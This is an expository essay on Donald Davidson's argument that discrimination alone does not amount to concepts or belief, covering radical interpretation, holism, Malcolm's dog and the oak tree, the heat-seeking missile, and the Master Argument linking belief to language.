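# Davidson on Discrimination, Concepts and Belief in Animals and Machines

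## The question and its terms before 1975

A sunflower turns towards the light, and a person looks out of the window and judges that it is day. Both respond to the sun. The person knows that the judgment could be wrong, because the brightness might come from a floodlight. The sunflower's movement may or may not benefit it, but few people would say that the plant believes anything. The disputed cases lie between these two. A pigeon pecks at one colour and ignores another, an infant tells its mother's face from a stranger's, and a computer sorts photographs. Each tells things apart, often very well, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about what more, if anything, is needed to have a belief about those things or a concept of them.

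The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) gave one of the strictest answers. He held that being able to tell things apart is not enough to have concepts of them, and that a creature has concepts and beliefs only if it can grasp that it might be wrong, has many connected beliefs, and communicates in language. He applied these conditions to anything that might think, including machines, and did not claim that no machine could ever meet them. His opponents think that belief comes in degrees or in several kinds, and that a creature without language can have some of it. Before turning to this subject, Davidson worked on decision theory in the 1950s and then on the meaning of sentences in ordinary languages. Most of the terms he used to discuss animals come from his work on meaning.

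Philosophers tied thought to language long before Davidson. René Descartes, in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), denied thought to animals and to any machine that people might build. He granted that a machine could utter words, even apt ones, such as a cry of pain when somebody touched it in a certain spot. But he thought no machine could arrange words in ever new ways to answer the sense of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human being can. He observed that magpies and parrots pronounce words without showing that they think what they are saying, while people born deaf and mute invent signs. His second test was the range of things a machine could do. It might do some things better than any person, but it would fail at others because it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Descartes regarded language as the outward sign of a rational soul. Davidson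 also tied thought to language, but for different reasons that did not involve a soul.

### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. The truth condition of a sentence is how the world has to be for the sentence to be true. A person can know a sentence's truth condition without being able to find out whether it is met. For example, anyone who reads English knows what it would take for "It rained on this spot a thousand years ago today" to be true, even with no way to check whether it did.

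A propositional attitude is a state, such as belief, desire or intention, that has a proposition as its content. Different attitudes can share the same content. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone who believes that there is eggplant for dinner holds a proposition true, and someone who desires that there be eggplant for dinner wants the same proposition to be true. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson identified these states by the sentences that report them, which contain a name or description of a creature, followed by a psychological verb such as "believes", "hopes" or "fears", and then a further sentence. He called all such states thoughts. An itch has no propositional content, so it is not a thought in this sense, and one can deny that dogs have thoughts without denying that they feel. Davidson saw no reason to be less kind to creatures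 without thought or language than to those with both.

Reports of propositional attitudes are semantically opaque, which means that swapping two names for the same thing can make a true report false. In most sentences, the swap preserves truth. The Earth moves, and the Earth is the planet on which Davidson was born in 1917, so the planet on which Davidson was born in 1917 moves. But the same swap makes the report that Galileo believed that the Earth moves false, since Galileo died in 1642 and had no beliefs about Davidson's birth. (The example comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, which applies it first to what Galileo said.) The philosophers Lepore and Ludwig point out that a belief report can also be true even if the sentence inside it is false, as when someone believes that the Earth stands still.

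Opacity arises because a belief report conveys how the believer thinks of a thing as well as which thing it is. A report that the sunflower turned towards the sun conveys only which thing it turned towards, so if the report is true, the sunflower also turned towards the nearest star, whether or not anyone knows that they are the same thing. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson used opacity as a test. If the choice between names for the same thing makes no difference to the truth of a report about what a creature "believes", it is doubtful that the word still reports a propositional attitude. He applied this test to a dog barking up an oak tree after a cat.

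### Discrimination

Psychologists use the word "discrimination" for an ability that they can describe without mentioning propositions. An organism discriminates between two kinds of thing if it responds to them differently, whether by nature, training or design. The usual laboratory procedure begins by rewarding one response to one stimulus. A hungry pigeon, for example, gets grain for pecking a disc when the disc glows green, but not when it glows red. After enough trials, the bird pecks at green but not at red. The experimenter then counts its pecks at colours not used in training, often without giving any reward, so that the test does not teach the bird something new. How far the pecking extends to neighbouring shades indicates which feature of the stimulus the bird has been trained to respond to.

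The stimuli can be much more varied than coloured discs. In their 1964 paper *Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon*, the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported an experiment in which pigeons were rewarded for pecking only when a photograph had a person in it. The people differed in age, clothing, position and distance, and some were partly hidden. The pigeons learned to sort the photographs and also sorted new ones.

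If "concept" is a name for the ability to sort new instances correctly, the title is right by definition. Davidson reserved the word for creatures that can judge, rightly or wrongly, that something belongs to a kind, and in that sense the experiment doesn't settle whether the birds had a concept. They would have pecked as they did if they judged that there was a person in the picture, but also if certain patterns of light set off pecking without any judgment. It is hard to see how more photographs could decide between these two descriptions, though they would make the sorting more impressive.

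### Radical interpretation

We need an account of how one person finds out what another thinks before we can say what further behaviour would decide the question. Davidson developed one for speakers. He took the setting from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who in *Word and Object* (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language has no known relation to hers. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist has to use episodes like this to build a manual for translating their language into her own, a task Quine called radical translation.

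Davidson's version, radical interpretation, is the task of working out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together, from behaviour and surroundings, with no prior knowledge of the language. *Donald Davidson* (Ludwig 2011) describes two differences from Quine's version. Quine's linguist matches utterances to patterns of stimulation at the speaker's sense organs, whereas Davidson's matches them to events that she and the speaker can both observe, such as the rabbit running past. Davidson's interpreter also seeks a theory that gives the truth condition of every sentence the speaker might utter, rather than just a list of paired sentences, since one can pair the sentences of two languages without understanding either.

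The form of that theory goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, and Davidson, in *Truth and Meaning* (1967), proposed to use it for natural languages. A language has infinitely many sentences but its speakers have finite capacities, so the theory must have a finite number of rules. Ludwig illustrates this with three rules for French. The name "Marie" refers to Mary. A name followed by "dort" makes a sentence that is true if and only if the bearer of the name is sleeping. "Ce n'est pas le cas que", placed before any sentence, makes a new sentence that is true if and only if the original is not. It follows that "Ce n'est pas le cas que Marie dort" is true if and only if Mary is not sleeping. Because one can apply the last rule any number of times, the three rules cover infinitely many sentences.

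Such a theory can be true and still fail to give meanings. Snow is white and grass is green, so it is true that "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, but this does not help a learner understand the sentence. Davidson's first defence was that the theory has to be correct for the whole language. A theory that switched white and green would give the wrong result when a speaker pointed at a lawn and said "That is white". But John Foster and Brian Loar showed in 1976 that a theory can meet this requirement and still fail to give meanings. For example, a theory could have a rule that "dort" is true of a person if and only if the person is sleeping and the Earth moves. Every truth condition would still be correct, because the Earth does move, but "dort" does not mean that the Earth moves. A good theory therefore needs a closer tie to its evidence. Davidson looked for that tie in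 how an interpreter would confirm the theory, which is the subject of his essay "Radical Interpretation" (1973).

The interpreter starts out knowing neither what a speaker's words mean nor what he believes. He says "Gavagai" partly because of what the word means and partly because of what he believes is in front of him, so she could work out either one if she knew the other. Davidson knew a precedent from decision theory. A person's choices depend both on what he wants and on how likely he thinks various outcomes are, and Frank Ramsey had shown in the 1920s how, under idealised conditions, a consistent pattern of choices can determine both together.

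To interpret speech, Davidson started from an attitude he called holding a sentence true. A speaker holds a sentence true if he believes that it is true, and an observer can often tell this, for instance from a sincere assertion, before she has any idea what the sentence means. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the interpreter notes that a man holds "Gavagai" true at noon on Saturday, with a rabbit in plain view. She observes other speakers on other days and generalises that speakers of this language hold "Gavagai" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. So far her result resembles the psychologist's record of when a pigeon pecks, except that she has already credited the speakers with one attitude, holding something true.

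Next she assumes that the speakers are mostly right about what is in front of them. This lets her conclude that "Gavagai" is true, when a speaker utters it, if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker at that time. From this meaning she can infer that a man who holds "Gavagai" true believes that he can see a rabbit. She then breaks sentences into words, guesses at rules like those in the French miniature, and tests them on sentences she has not heard before.

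The interpreter relies on the principle of charity, whose name and idea Davidson adapted from Quine. She assumes that a speaker's beliefs, especially about things in plain sight, are largely true and are about the things that cause them. She also assumes that his beliefs and actions largely cohere. Davidson illustrates this second assumption with a man who pulls at both ends of a piece of rope. We can easily explain what he is doing by saying that he wants to break the rope. It would take elaborate support to show instead that he is struggling against himself and wants the rope to move in two opposite directions.

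Under the principle of charity, a speaker can still be mistaken. Suppose a speaker says "Gavagai" at dusk, of a cat in long grass. The interpreter can widen the meaning of the word to include cats, or keep the meaning and attribute the remark to poor light. She will prefer whichever makes better sense of the rest of what he says and does. Changing the beliefs she ascribes to him requires changing the meanings she assigns to his words, which may require further changes to the beliefs. She adjusts both until they fit together, and never tests the ascription of a single belief by itself.

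Davidson drew conclusions about the nature of minds from this account of interpretation, though he did not offer it as a description of what goes on in people's heads during a conversation. Quine had argued that people learn language from what they can observe of one another, so the facts about meaning must be open to observers. Davidson agreed, and treated belief in the same way. Suppose that an interpreter with all the behavioural evidence could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means and thinks. Then the assumptions she cannot do without are conditions that anything must meet to have meanings and thoughts, and not just her own working rules. This let Davidson move from "an interpreter has to take speakers to be mostly right" to "speakers are mostly right". *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces two more of his conclusions to constraints on the interpreter: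 that no strict laws govern the mental, and that only creatures in communication with others can think.

Much depends on that move, and one can resist it. More than one theory may fit everything a speaker says and does, and the theories may take his words to be about different things. Ludwig observes that one would naturally conclude that there is more evidence than the interpreter has. Charity might then be indispensable to her without being evidence of what thinking requires. Davidson answered that the theories differ only as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do, which give different numbers to the same temperatures. This answer works only if meaning and belief consist entirely in the pattern the theories share, which the critic doubts.

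Davidson did not hold that thoughts are nothing but behaviour. In *Rational Animals* he allowed that people normally know what they themselves believe and want without observing anything. He claimed that an observer can, in favourable circumstances, find out what someone else thinks, and that there is no thought without a very complex pattern of actual and potential behaviour. With a speaker, the observer has many sentences to work with, and the words in each recur in others. With a creature that does not speak, she has only its other actions. An action, like an utterance, depends on two unknowns, which for an action are a belief and a desire. A dog that runs to a gate may want food and believe there is food beyond it, or want company and believe its owner is coming.

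## Whether a dog can have one belief without many others, 1972–2000

In 1972 the American philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but turns just before reaching it and climbs a maple. The dog misses the turn, puts its front paws on the oak and barks up into the branches. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would very probably be right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, he was answering Descartes. Malcolm granted that a dog, unlike a person, cannot entertain the thought that the cat is in the tree, but he did not see this as a reason to doubt that the dog thinks the cat is there.

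Davidson took up the story in *Rational Animals* and pointed out that the watchers attribute more than a belief to the dog. They suppose that it wants to catch the cat, that it ran to the oak because of this desire and a belief about where the cat went, and that it is barking out of frustration. If they may infer the belief, they may also infer the desire. But Davidson doubted that they could say which belief they had inferred.

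### The oldest tree in sight

The oak is the oldest tree the watchers can see. Suppose it is also the tree the cat climbed the last time the dog chased it. Davidson found it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree in sight, or that it climbed the same tree as before. These questions have answers when we ask them about a person. A girl at the window may think that the cat went up the oak but not that it went up the oldest tree in sight, because she believes the maple is older. If somebody tells her that the cat is in the oldest tree, she will disagree. The dog does nothing comparable. If nothing it could do would favour one report over the other, the watchers' report fails Davidson's opacity test, and they may not be reporting a propositional attitude.

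The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn took Davidson to be arguing that a creature has no thoughts if we cannot verify what it thinks. They objected that failing to prove what a dog thinks does not show that it thinks nothing. Davidson denied relying on this principle, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was trying only to shake our confidence in the reports. But he did assume, without defending the assumption, that thoughts are open to observers. Someone who thinks there may be facts about a dog's mind that no observer could discover will reject that assumption and find the point about the oldest tree largely unconvincing.

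Davidson's two questions are also less alike than he made them seem. A tree's age makes no difference to anything a dog does, but whether the cat has climbed it before might. An experimenter could hide food in a tall box on the left of a room, with a flat box on the right, and swap the boxes while the dog is outside. If the dog goes left, it was keeping track of the place, and if it goes right, it was keeping track of the box. Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and José Bermúdez recommended research of this kind. They added that we can stipulate what the words in our reports mean, so that a report ascribes no more than the animal's behaviour supports. This would narrow the range of reports a good deal. But a sceptic can still describe the result as discrimination between places that involves no proposition, just as a sceptic can with the pigeons and their photographs.

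The Australian philosopher David Armstrong had already offered a different defence in 1973. He argued that when we say a dog believes its master is at the door, we use our own words to pick out a man, a door and a relation between them, and we leave open how the dog picks them out. The dog has some concept that applies to the man, another that applies to the door, and another that applies in roughly the cases where we would say "at". We can then replace one name for the man with another without making the report false, because we never claimed to describe how the dog thinks of him. Armstrong thought animal psychologists might need generations to discover the exact content of the belief.

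Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, doubted that our ordinary reports work like this. Armstrong's proposal lets us swap predicates as well as names. Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman will audit his class. Suppose also that, by coincidence, the people who will audit it are exactly those who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. By Armstrong's rule, Jones believes that the chairman has seen a panda born, which is plainly wrong. Stich granted that Armstrong could invent a new verb that obeys the rule.

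In any case, Davidson thought the psychologists' discoveries would not show what a dog believes. In his example, a dog named Fido will do all his tricks for a bone and refuses other rewards. After years of work, psychologists have a complete list of the shapes, textures and chemical properties that set off Fido's response, and an object with all of them lies in front of him. We still cannot say what Fido believes. He does not believe that there is a bone there, since he ignores some real bones, cannot tell others from good fakes, and has no idea what bones do in a body. It is even less plausible that he believes there is an object with those geometrical and chemical properties, since he would need to know some geometry and chemistry.

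Davidson replied to proposals like Armstrong's that a report of a dog's belief may leave out how the dog picks out the tree, but still implies that the dog has some way of doing so. He thought the dog could not believe that the thing in front of it is a tree unless the dog also believed a good deal about trees.

### What a belief about a tree requires

Davidson's holism is the claim that a belief has its content only through its relations to many other beliefs and attitudes. A creature with beliefs about trees would believe such things as that they grow, that they need soil and water, that they have leaves or needles, and that they burn. There is no fixed list of these beliefs, but if a creature had almost none, we would have no reason to say that its belief was about a tree rather than a tall brown thing or a place where cats vanish. The creature would also need beliefs about particular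 things, such as that the cat it saw running a moment ago is still nearby. Davidson thought that whichever belief we first attribute to the dog, we soon come to others that it would need and that we have no idea how to look for.

In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson had used the example of some of the ancients, who, we say, believed that the Earth was flat. The Earth is one of several large, cool, solid bodies that circle a very large, hot star. He asked whether it is certain that someone who believes none of this is thinking about the Earth, but he did not insist on an answer. His point was that a person needs true beliefs about a thing in order to have false ones about it: "the more things a believer is right about, the sharper his errors are." He concluded that any one of a person's beliefs may be false, but that most of them cannot be false together.

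Some relations between beliefs are logical. If a man says that the cat is in the oak, that oaks are trees, and that the cat is not in a tree, we suppose he has misspoken or not thought it through. If he contradicted himself like this about everything, we could no longer say what he believed. Davidson concluded that a creature with even one propositional attitude must have a largely correct logic. He allowed that people are often irrational, but he thought of irrationality as a disorder that only a mostly rational creature can have.

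In *The Problem of Objectivity* (1995), Davidson extended the point from believing to wondering. Someone who wonders whether she is seeing a black snake must already have many beliefs. She must have some idea of what a snake is, for example that it is an animal, has no feet and is smaller than a mountain. She must also know that if the thing is black, it is not green, and that seeing requires eyes. She would need many beliefs of this sort to hope or fear that it was a black snake, too.

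Davidson then tried to imagine a creature with a single belief, that the sun is now shining. It might seek out sunny places, hang things out to dry and even put on sunglasses. But one could easily design a machine to do all this, and we would not credit it with a thought. Before crediting the creature with the belief, Davidson wanted evidence that it understands what it is for the sun to shine, which means evidence that it could believe falsely that the sun is shining. It could provide this evidence by showing that it grasps the parts of the thought separately (the sun, shining, the present moment) and knows how to combine them, but a creature that can do this has many other beliefs.

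One might reply that a creature could have the thought and yet behave exactly like the machine in every possible situation. Davidson answered that this begs the question by assuming that a creature can have a thought without being able to show that it grasps it. His objection is fair, but he assumed the opposite. The example of the sun will persuade those who already agree that a creature must be able to show its understanding in what it does.

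Beliefs also depend on attitudes of other kinds, and those attitudes depend on beliefs. People want money because they believe it will get them things they need or value, and a person cannot be proud of winning a prize unless she believes she won it. It is less obvious that beliefs depend on other attitudes, but Davidson pointed to decision theory, where a person's beliefs are inferred from her choices. So if the watchers at the window attributed to the dog a belief about the cat, they would also have to attribute to it wants, expectations and perhaps disappointments, each of which needs further beliefs.

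### Fodor and Lepore's objections

If beliefs depend on one another in this way, a change in one might seem to change them all. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this worry in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), where they asked whether a mind could have just one thought. Lepore (1996), in *Reflexions sobre l'holisme*, an essay published in Catalan, explains the question by comparison with other properties. A world could contain just one rock, but nothing can be a sibling unless at least one other thing is too, and nothing can be a member of a crowd unless many other things are. Holists think beliefs are like members of a crowd, in that nothing can be a belief unless many other things are beliefs too.

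Fodor and Lepore suspected that philosophers slide into this view by starting from the plausible idea that nobody can believe one thing without believing some other thing, then adding that no principled line separates the further beliefs a person must have from those she can do without. It seems to follow that she must have all of them, which is absurd. But Lepore later admitted that he and Fodor had trouble finding a holist who had made this argument. He also noticed that its starting point is ambiguous. It could mean that someone who believes she sees a snake must have some further beliefs or other, or that there is a particular further belief she must have. Lepore's reconstruction of the argument requires the second reading. Davidson, who repeatedly said that there is no fixed list of required beliefs, needed only the first.

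Another objection from Fodor and Lepore does not depend on how anyone arrives at holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes someone who used to believe that dogs are good pets and now believes that they are not. If the content of each belief depends on all the others, she no longer means the same by "dog" and "pet", so there is no single proposition that she first accepted and then rejected. Two people who differ in any belief would likewise share none. Psychologists could not say that thirsty people who believe there is water in front of them usually try to drink it, since no two people would have that belief. If Davidson's argument shows that two neighbours at the window cannot both believe that the cat is in the oak, then its conclusion that the dog cannot believe this reveals nothing special about dogs.

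These consequences follow from an extreme form of holism, on which the content of every belief depends on the content of every other. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, argued that this doctrine is self-contradictory and doubted that anyone, including Davidson, had seriously held it. On a more moderate view, having a belief requires having some of a range of related beliefs, and two people can share a belief even if they disagree about much else.

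Davidson explicitly rejected the extreme view in 1995. Changing the tension on one part of a spider's web moves many other parts, but adjustments elsewhere can keep most of them where they were. Similarly, someone who gives up a belief must also give up others logically tied to it, but can usually keep the rest. Beliefs also differ in how much they contribute to the content of other beliefs. The belief that it is raining today adds almost nothing to a person's other beliefs about rain, except those logically connected with it, while the belief that rain comes from condensing water adds a great deal.

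The comparison allows some parts of the web to shift a little. Davidson therefore held that two people can have the same thought without having anything identical in their minds, as long as their states are similar enough for each to interpret the other. Fodor and Lepore objected that a holist cannot explain this similarity. If we say that a husband and wife mean much the same by "cat" because they both believe that cats are mammals and are smaller than dogs, we assume that they already mean the same by "mammal" and "dog".

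Davidson can answer this better than many holists can, because his radical interpreter starts with things that she and the speaker can both see, so they have something in common before she knows what else he believes. This works less well for distant things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the city of Omaha, about which a person who grew up there and one who has never been there may share very few beliefs. Pessin's *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (1995) accepted that holism has, in principle, the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but argued that it can avoid them in practice.

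However, relying on shared objects weakens Davidson's case against attributing beliefs to the dog, because the dog can see the cat and the tree too. If shared objects can keep the content of a belief the same for two people who believe different things about cats, we need a reason why they could not do so, at least in part, for a person and a dog.

Ludwig also separated holism about content from a point about evidence that people easily confuse with it. An interpreter has to judge her theory of a speaker as a whole, because every ascription affects how well the theory fits the evidence. But scientists judge theories about comets as wholes too, and it doesn't follow that what makes something a comet depends on the rest of the theory. So Davidson could not establish holism about belief just from the fact that we never test the ascription of one belief by itself. He needed the examples of the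 tree, the snake and the sun, in which having the other beliefs seems to be part of having the belief in question.

### Whether one belief could stand alone

Fodor preferred a theory on which the content of a thought does not depend on the thinker's other beliefs. On his view, a symbol in the mind means *horse* because horses cause it to occur, with some complicated additions to allow for mistakes. This allows for a creature that has a symbol for cats but no beliefs about animals, fur or claws. If the theory is right, a dog would not need Davidson's long list of beliefs about trees to have a belief about a tree.

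Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, argued that opacity makes it hard for Fodor to do without holism. He used Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who grows up in Paris and learns to say "Londres est jolie". Pierre then moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there and says "London is not pretty", without realising that it is the same city. If a thought about London consists only in a connection with London, Pierre contradicts himself, although he reasons well. Fodor's solution was that Pierre has two mental words for one city. Bilgrami replied with another of Kripke's cases, in which a man hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman and does not realise that they are the same person. Although the man hears only one name, Fodor could say that he has two mental words, but our reason for thinking so is that he draws different conclusions about the pianist and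 the statesman. To explain the case, we have to look at how his thoughts connect with one another, which is what Fodor wanted to leave out.

By 1996 Lepore had doubts about such theories himself. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its undetached parts, so it is hard to explain by causes alone why "rabbit" means one and not the other. A purely causal theory also seems to allow a mind that reasons exactly as Fodor does but whose predicates all stand for the property of being a cow. Lepore found it hard to take seriously a mind whose only thought was that all French literary critics are holists. He also found it implausible that everything a person believes about those critics affects what the thought means.

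A belief may still require other beliefs, but only a few. Hans-Johann Glock defended a position of this kind in 2000. He thought that Davidson's points about opacity and holism show how far thought depends on language, but that neither rules out simple thoughts in animals. When we say that the dog thinks the cat is in the tree, our words have connections that go well beyond anything in the dog's behaviour, so the report fits badly, but Glock did not conclude that the dog has no thought to report.

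A dog might have a small web of beliefs about trees. It may treat them as things that stay put, that cats climb and that it cannot climb itself, and if it sees the cat go up the tree, it may stop searching under the porch. Davidson would ask how we know that each of these is a belief, and he thought that developed thought also needs something like "not", "all" and "some". With "not" alone, a creature that can judge that some water is safe to drink can form endlessly many further judgments. But Davidson had made small webs hard to exclude. If there is no fixed list of beliefs about trees, then no particular belief, such as that trees need water, is required, and many small children who talk about trees do not know this. In 1982 he called the difference between having some propositional attitudes and having none dramatic, though he allowed for borderline cases. In 1995 he wrote that the cases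 form a continuum, and he saw little use in fixing the exact point at which thought starts. Holism rules out a creature with only one belief, but it does not settle how many are enough, so it cannot by itself show that the dog has no beliefs.

Stich had reached a different compromise. He held that we can say what a creature believes only if its beliefs largely match our own. Fido's do not, so we cannot say what he believes. (Davidson required true beliefs rather than shared ones, but the two requirements are nearly equivalent if most of our beliefs are true.) Still, Fido has states that arise from perception, combine with his desires and lead to action, as beliefs do. Borrowing a phrase from his young son, Stich concluded that animals have beliefs a little bit and a little bit they don't, because he thought our everyday notion of belief does not settle whether to call these states beliefs.

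This is a serious problem for the claim that Fido has beliefs. Stich acknowledged that if we cannot say what a state's content is, we have no obvious way to call it true or false, and for Davidson a state that cannot be false is not a belief. Stich replied that if beliefs must have contents we can state, a future scientist whose theory is quite unlike any of ours would have no beliefs about it either. But we could try to learn the scientist's theory by learning his language, and Fido has no language for us to learn.

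### The heat-seeking missile

The best evidence for Malcolm's side is that belief and desire explain so much of what animals do. Fido scratches at the door because he wants a bone and believes his master will open it if he scratches. Stich argued that we explain people's behaviour in the same way and for much the same reasons. Since people and other animals are related and behave alike in many ways, he thought it unlikely that this kind of explanation was right for people but wrong for dogs.

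Davidson agreed that such explanations work for dogs, and even for frogs, and that we have no general and practical alternative, but he denied that this makes them true. Suppose somebody who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles watches one follow an aeroplane. He may have no better explanation than that the missile wants to destroy the aeroplane and believes it can do so by moving as it does. He may be justified in saying so, but he is wrong. Davidson said he knew better, even without knowing how the missile worked, because he knew that the people who designed and built it had the desire and beliefs in question. Davidson's explanation still mentions a purpose, but it does not credit the missile with the wide range of behaviour that a thinking creature must be capable of.

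The missile example shows that an explanation in terms of belief can be useful, justified and false. It does not show that this is so for the dog, and Davidson pointed out two differences. Many animals are far more like people in the range of what they do, and we often have no better explanation of their behaviour. The second difference is serious because the ignorant observer of the missile is corrected by learning that the beliefs and desires belong to the engineers. Nobody designed the dog to chase cats up trees as engineers designed the missile, and if breeders did something similar, their beliefs were not about this cat and this oak. To reject Malcolm's explanation, Davidson needed to name something that belief requires and the dog lacks.

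In *Rational Animals*, Davidson wrote that opacity and holism do not demonstrate that thought needs language, and suggest only that there probably cannot be much thought without it. He therefore based his case mainly on a further claim, that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and supported it with an argument about what it takes to be surprised.

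## Whether having a belief requires the concept of belief, 1975–2015

Davidson first claimed that belief requires the concept of belief in a few sentences near the end of *Thought and Talk*. He wrote that nobody can have a belief "unless he understands the possibility of being mistaken", and that understanding this means grasping the contrast between true and false belief. He thought the contrast could arise only where creatures interpret one another's speech. Fellows, in *Animal Belief* (1998), quotes the whole defence because it is so short. Davidson gave the claim several pages in *Rational Animals*, but he put "argument" in quotation marks and admitted that one could challenge his reasoning at several points.

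Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), calls this his Master Argument and sets it out in numbered steps, roughly as follows:

1. If a creature has any propositional attitude, it has beliefs.
2. If it has beliefs, it has the concept of belief.
3. If it has the concept of belief, it has language.
4. Therefore, if a creature has any propositional attitude, it has language.

The three premises entail the conclusion. Roskies and Fellows both accept premise 1, which follows from Davidson's holism. The dispute is about premises 2 and 3.

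The language Davidson required for thought was mainly the ability to understand others. He argued in 1975 that a creature without thoughts about what another's words mean has no thoughts at all, but he did not try to show that anyone who can interpret speech must also be able to speak. He also allowed for thoughts that the thinker has no words for. He used "concept of belief" to mean the concept of a state that can be true or false regardless of what the creature in that state wants to be the case. A creature with this concept therefore has the concept of objective truth.

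### The coin in the pocket

In Davidson's example, he believes that there is a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. A loud noise could have startled him even if he had no beliefs, but to change his mind he must first believe that the coin is there and later believe that it is not. He could still do this without thinking about belief. One belief about the pocket would replace another, as when a clerk rubs out a figure in a ledger and writes in a new one, leaving no sign that the old figure was wrong.

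To be surprised, in Davidson's sense, he must also be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes. He comes to think that his earlier belief was false, and because this thought is about a belief, he can have it only if he has the concept of belief.

To get from this point about surprise to premise 2, Davidson claimed that no creature could have the many beliefs that any one belief requires without being open to such surprises. His reason was that if he believes he has a coin, something might happen that would change his mind. That is plausible, but by his own account a person can change his mind without being surprised. A creature whose beliefs were replaced like the figures in the ledger could change its mind often and never think that it had been wrong. Davidson needed a reason to deny that such a creature has beliefs, and his coin example does not provide one.

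Davidson claimed only that a creature with any beliefs must have some beliefs about beliefs. He did not hold that all thinking is self-conscious, or that whoever believes there is a coin in his pocket must also believe that he believes it. Most of a person's beliefs can come and go without any further belief about them. He was inclined to think that every surprise involves the thought that an earlier belief was false, but he did not insist on it.

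Malcolm thought that a dog can have a belief about a cat, and that only awareness of one's own awareness requires language. Davidson agreed that this awareness requires language, but held that a creature that cannot think about its beliefs has no beliefs.

### Arthur the superdog

The philosopher Donald Weiss replied to Malcolm with a story about Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet. Arthur hatches alone on Earth, never meets another creature and has no language. People watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he finds a piece of shiny metal, heats it in his fire and tries to hammer it out, but the heat has not softened it. He tries again, more slowly, and fails again. He repeatedly paces and sits down, then stares ahead for fifteen minutes without moving. Then he leaps up, piles a lot of wood on the fire, heats the metal again and hammers it successfully. Afterward he cooks himself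 a leisurely meal.

Weiss thought this was strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson complained that Weiss's description begged the question, but he agreed that much depends on whether we can describe Arthur as surprised. If Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and thinks about them. Since Arthur has no language, premise 3 would then be false. Davidson therefore had to say either that Arthur is not surprised or that no creature without language could behave as Arthur does, but he did not return to the story to say which.

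The story can also be described in a way that suits neither Weiss nor Davidson. Arthur may have believed that metals soften in his fire and then worked out that this one needed a hotter fire. These thoughts are about metal and fire, and he could have spent the fifteen minutes on them without considering his own beliefs. Arthur would then have beliefs but no thoughts about believing, which is how Malcolm saw the dog. To defend premise 2, Davidson had to show that no such creature is possible.

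### From the concept of belief to language

Davidson begins his case for premise 3 by arguing that discrimination and learning do not show a grasp of objective truth. He thought a creature could successfully discriminate among colours, tastes, sounds and shapes, learn to find more food, and respond to new stimuli as it did to old ones, all without showing that it grasps the difference between what it believes and what is the case.

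Conversation shows that speakers understand that beliefs can be mistaken. Suppose one person says there is a coin in the pocket and another says there is not. They disagree only if they are talking about the same coin and the same pocket, and if both understand that at most one of them is right. Each must therefore think that they share a world and that either of them can be wrong about it.

This supports the converse of premise 3, that anyone who converses has the concept of belief. Fellows made the same criticism of the argument from radical interpretation, citing a 1980 paper by John Bishop. An interpreter must have beliefs about a speaker's beliefs, but it doesn't follow that whoever has beliefs about beliefs is an interpreter. Davidson admitted in *Rational Animals* that he did not know how to show that a creature could get the concept of objective truth only through communication, but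 added that he had no idea how else a creature could get it. Instead of a proof, he offered an analogy with triangulation, in which surveyors find an object's distance by sighting it from two positions.

### Belief without reflection

Fellows describes coming home to a dark house. His dog rushes at him, growling, but when he turns on the light the growls become whimpers. The most natural explanation is that the dog did not at first realise that the man was its master. If so, the dog got something wrong and then got it right. Fellows asks why it should also have to recognise that it had been wrong. Changes in the world might create, alter or remove a creature's beliefs without any reflection by the creature.

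Peter Carruthers, Michael Tye and John Searle all object to premise 2. They agree that a belief is the sort of state that evidence can change, but deny that the believer has to be aware of the change as a change in belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers (2008) developed this objection in the most detail, with an account of surprise that requires no second-order belief. In his account, a mechanism in the head receives two contents, that there is a coin in the pocket and that there is no coin in the pocket. It detects the conflict between them without needing the information that the person believes either one. It then releases chemicals that heighten alertness, widens the eyes and directs attention to the empty pocket. Carruthers takes surprise to be the awareness of these effects.

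If Carruthers is right, Davidson cannot infer from a creature's surprise that it has the concept of belief. Davidson could give up the word "surprise", and Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, observes that he seems to have done so in later papers. Davidson could still ask why the states that feed the mechanism count as beliefs. Carruthers starts with a person who believes there is a coin in his pocket and explains what happens when he finds none. Carruthers assumes that a creature can have such beliefs without the concept of belief, which Davidson denied.

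Premise 2 does not lead to a regress, although it seems to, because Davidson did not say that each belief needs another belief about it. If he had, a belief about a coin would require a second belief about the first, the second would require a third, and so on without end. A creature with a thousand beliefs about coins and pockets and a few about its own mistakes would meet his requirement. Those few need no further beliefs about them, because they already involve the concept of belief.

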